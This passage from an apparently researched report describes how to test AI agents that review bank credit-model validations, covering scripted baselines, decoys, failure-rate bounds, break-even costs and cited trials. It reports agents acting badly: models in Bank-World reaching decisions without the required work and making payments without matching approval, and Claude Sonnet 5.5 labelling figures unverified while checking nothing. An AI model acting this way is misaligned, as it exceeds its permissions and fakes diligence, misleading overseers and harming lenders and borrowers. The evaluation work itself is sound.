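| Q926 | Nothing, but it has three harmless changes that act as decoys | – |

In Q718, the wrong weight cuts the estimated probability of default (PD) from 15.7% to 7.2% for an applicant who uses 90% of their credit. The score rises from 536 to 561, so the lender approves someone it should refuse. P1 catches this by running 40 chosen inputs through the scorecard and comparing the results with a separate calculation. In Q204, the PD is 4.6 percentage points too low, but the lender refuses the applicant either way, so a test that compared only the decisions would miss the fault.

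Five scripts then stood in for an agent. The ideal script gives the right answers. The parrot script repeats whatever P1 reports, and a third script does the same but escalates every case. A fourth also reports harmless differences as faults, and a fifth also accepts everything the developer wrote as true.

| | Ideal | Parrot | Escalates everything | Flags decoys | Trusts the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
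| Cases judged correctly | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All faults found | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Faults found beyond P1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Decoys flagged | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Unnecessary actions | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| False statements endorsed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

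The first two rows don't distinguish between the four flawed scripts. A bank that looked only at them might conclude that each script finds 60% of faults, although all three faults came from P1. The other rows show that none of the four detects any additional faults and three cause extra problems.

Ahmadi Achachlouei then extended P1 to check each segment's defaults, so it now reports the fault in Q593. The parrot's score rose to 5 of 6 cases and 4 of 5 faults, although the parrot had not changed. A bank could easily mistake a rise like this for an improvement in its agent.

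No AI agent took part in this test. The same author wrote the cases, the scripts and the scoring rules, so the test shows only that the scoring can distinguish known behaviours. It is still unknown whether a real agent would find anything beyond P1.

Earlier versions of the test software also had nine defects, yet passed all their own checks. In one, the instructions hinted at the answer. In another, the program never ran the scorecard it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed. The current version rejects all 16 reconstructions of these defects, but three reworded hints still get past its 64 checks. Someone who didn't write the test cases should therefore check them for hints before an agent sees them.

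Tests of real agents support the concern about simple accuracy. *Bank-World* (2026) covers 1,600 attempts at 50 banking tasks. Models frequently reached an acceptable decision without doing the required work, and some made payments without a matching approval. A score based only on the final decision would miss both problems.

### Choosing faults and decoys

Tests of agent reviewers need decoys (correct items mixed in with the faulty ones) as much as tests of human reviewers do. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a language model that reviewed diagrams of arguments found nearly all the planted defects, so a test with only faulty diagrams would have made it look almost perfect. But it also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams, and on 6.2% of the correct ones its verdict changed across three identical requests.

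Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models that review the code for computer chips, reports that testing with artificial faults hid cases in which the models missed bugs. It recommends using real defects where possible. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers and judged that 34% didn't fit the surrounding text. A reviewer could spot some of these from awkward wording alone.

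A bank's old validation findings are a good source of realistic faults. The bank could reintroduce an error that staff once corrected, such as a 60-day definition of default, and see whether the agent notices. The cases should stay private, since a published case may end up in the next model's training data.

The test cases may also contain real faults that nobody planted. In Song's experiments on review by a second model, a correct report of such a fault counted as a false alarm, which made good reviewers look worse. The protocol avoids this by having two independent validators judge each output and a third person settle disagreements.

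The choice of faults also affects how well P1 does. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), fixed checks found all 27 planted defects in medical manuscripts and a language model found 11. The checks covered the same types of defect as the test, which favoured them. The language model found 5 of 6 wrongly named reporting standards but only 1 of 5 defects in code. If a bank plants only faults that its fixed tests can detect, no agent can earn detection credit. The bank should include some faults that require judgement, such as the missing evidence in Q861.

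### How many clean trials are enough

An agent can pass every trial and still have a high failure rate. If it fails in a share p of cases, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

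After 12 clean trials, the agent could still fail in more than one case in five. When no trials fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a 1% bound requires about 300 trials. A single failure raises that to about 470. Even a 1% failure rate could mean five failures a month at a lender whose agent writes 500 reports a month.

The trials have to be independent. Testing an agent on 299 slightly different copies of one loan book is weak evidence of how it handles other loan books, so under the protocol, variants of the same case count as one trial.

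Counting variants separately can change a decision. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model write short briefs with figures from company filings, and found no errors in 140 of them. This puts an upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate, below the 4.5% at which Lijo calculates that a full check would pay for itself. Lijo acknowledges that treating the briefs as independent is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of filings. With 20 independent trials, the bound would be 14%, which is above that threshold, so the bank should keep checking.

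For some failures, a bank shouldn't rely on counting the times an agent behaved well. If an agent must never approve a model, the bank should withhold that permission and try to bypass the restriction, because 299 runs without a violation don't prove that the software would stop one.

### Break-even hours

An agent that finds no new faults can still be worth having if it saves enough time. The protocol calculates the hours it has to save on each engagement, meaning each validation job:

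Break-even hours = (fixed cost ÷ number of engagements + running cost per engagement) ÷ cost of a staff hour

In Ahmadi Achachlouei's example, the fixed cost is $100,000, the running cost is $100 per engagement and a staff hour costs $150. With 20 engagements, the fixed cost is $5,000 per engagement, so the agent has to save $5,100 ÷ $150 = 34 staff hours on each one to break even. It has to save about 67 hours on each with 10 engagements and 14 hours with 50. A small bank may therefore lose money on an agent that pays for itself at a large one.

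The saving has to be net of the time people spend checking the agent's work, answering its questions and correcting its mistakes. If an agent saves an average of 60 hours of drafting but adds 20 hours of checking, the average net saving is 40 hours. That may not be enough, because the protocol requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed the break-even figure. If the interval runs from 30 to 50 hours, the agent fails the test at 20 engagements.

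The formula also leaves out the consequences of errors that get through, which the protocol covers with separate safety limits. Lijo divides the time saved by the number of extra errors to find how long an error can take to deal with before the tool stops saving time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

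If the 40 hours are certain, they exceed the break-even figure by 6 hours, which is worth $900 per engagement, or $18,000 over 20 engagements. If the agent lets through one extra error in every 20 engagements, an error like the faulty join, which cost $60,000 in the earlier example, would turn that gain into a loss.

### Trials in audit and legal review

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of agents as reviewers in 2026. It gave ten models 45 audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. Other AI agents had filled in the workpapers, and the models had to correct any errors while preserving correct work. Licensed auditors had prepared or reviewed the reference answers.

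Before the review, 13 of the 45 workpapers passed every scored check. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them, 28 passed. The other models raised the number to between 15 and 21. Some workpapers scored lower after the review, so the agents also damaged correct work.

This is good evidence that an agent can improve another agent's work, and the errors were real, not planted. But the test has no P1 arm, so nobody knows how many of the 15 extra passes could have come from fixed tests. The share is probably substantial for some types of workpaper. When agents filled in the workpapers themselves, they passed 95% of those that checked whether the list of journal entries was complete, which software can often do by comparing totals, but only 8% of those on revenue.

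The time savings are also uncertain. Agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes for work that the auditors estimated at 2 to 12 hours, but the estimates leave out the time for senior review and corrections, which the break-even calculation requires. Huang and colleagues note that the agents' fragmented writing and long accounts of their methods made the work harder to review. Much of the research team worked at Modus Audit, which supported the project.

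Results also depend on the agent's settings. GPT-6 Astra got a full pass on 24% of the workpapers it completed at its lowest reasoning effort and 71% at its highest, while the average cost rose from $1.32 to $8.27. A bank therefore has to hold both the model and its settings constant when it compares P1 with P2.

In Lijo's experiment, a real agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, behaved much like the script that trusts the developer. It reviewed 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a planted wrong figure. When it knew the true error rate of 30%, it corrected all 12. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 errors. Warning it that the figure was unverified barely helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

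If P1 included a comparison with the filings, even the 12 corrections would not count as detections by the reviewer, because the software that scored the briefs could detect every wrong figure. In a separate comparison, a cheap model drafted 20 briefs and Sonnet checked every line without correcting anything. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through. The study used one reviewing model and one kind of task, so other agents may respond differently to a false error rate.

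Other trials compare people with AI help to people without it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt lawsuits met the legal requirements for a ruling against a borrower who hadn't responded. Those with an AI assistant were more accurate and 24–34% faster. This controlled comparison is stronger evidence than a supplier's estimate, but it still compares P0 with P2, so fixed software might have produced part of the gain, for example by checking that the amount requested matches the original complaint.

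Surveys can't replace such trials. The University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026) describes a survey of experienced auditors on whether they thought AI improved quality and efficiency. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports that half of surveyed finance leaders said AI had improved their latest audit. Neither survey measures how many errors anyone found.

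### Reports from banks

Banks mostly report time savings. Business News This Week's *ABN AMRO Partners With Taktile on AI Credit Policies* describes a 12-week pilot at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, in which the time needed for a rule change fell from six months to 24 hours. The bank and its supplier, Taktile, turned 14 credit policy standards into software and used AI to test possible changes on about 2,700 past applications. They found changes that would make more customers eligible without increasing defaults in the historical data.

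This is almost the same as the original attribution problem. Turning policies into software and testing them on past applications are both part of P1, and the announcement doesn't describe a trial of these steps without AI. The old process may have taken six months largely because engineers had to change old systems. The 24 hours may not include approval, since any real change would still go through the bank's normal process. The result on defaults also calls for caution, because a bank usually has no repayment records for applicants it refused.

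At TD Bank, an agent checks mortgage applicants' documents and summarises them for the person who decides. American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* gives the saving in its title. Some of the 15 hours may be time that applications spent waiting, and cutting that time doesn't reduce staff costs. DBS has announced only a target for its credit memo agents, not a measured result. According to finews.asia, memos and related work take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, so a 30% cut, the smallest DBS is aiming for, would free up to 12% of it.

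McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* estimates that automation can cut model validation time by 30–50%. It adds that agents could increase the saving but doesn't estimate by how much, so the only figure is for the gain from P0 to P1. Nobody has compared the Okpala crews with fixed tests, so they don't show how much agents add either.

### A pilot with a real agent

Ahmadi Achachlouei has specified a pilot that would begin to measure whether an agent adds anything to the review. One agent would review 24 submissions, two versions of each of 12 independently written cases. Two validators would score the outputs without knowing which arm of the pilot each came from or seeing each other's scores.

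The pilot tests whether the measurement is practical. It would fail if fewer than 20 outputs were complete, if the validators disagreed too often, or if the median output took more than 30 minutes to judge. The pilot is too small to establish that the agent is safe or saves money. Even if all 24 outputs were free of failures, they would count as only 12 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 22%.
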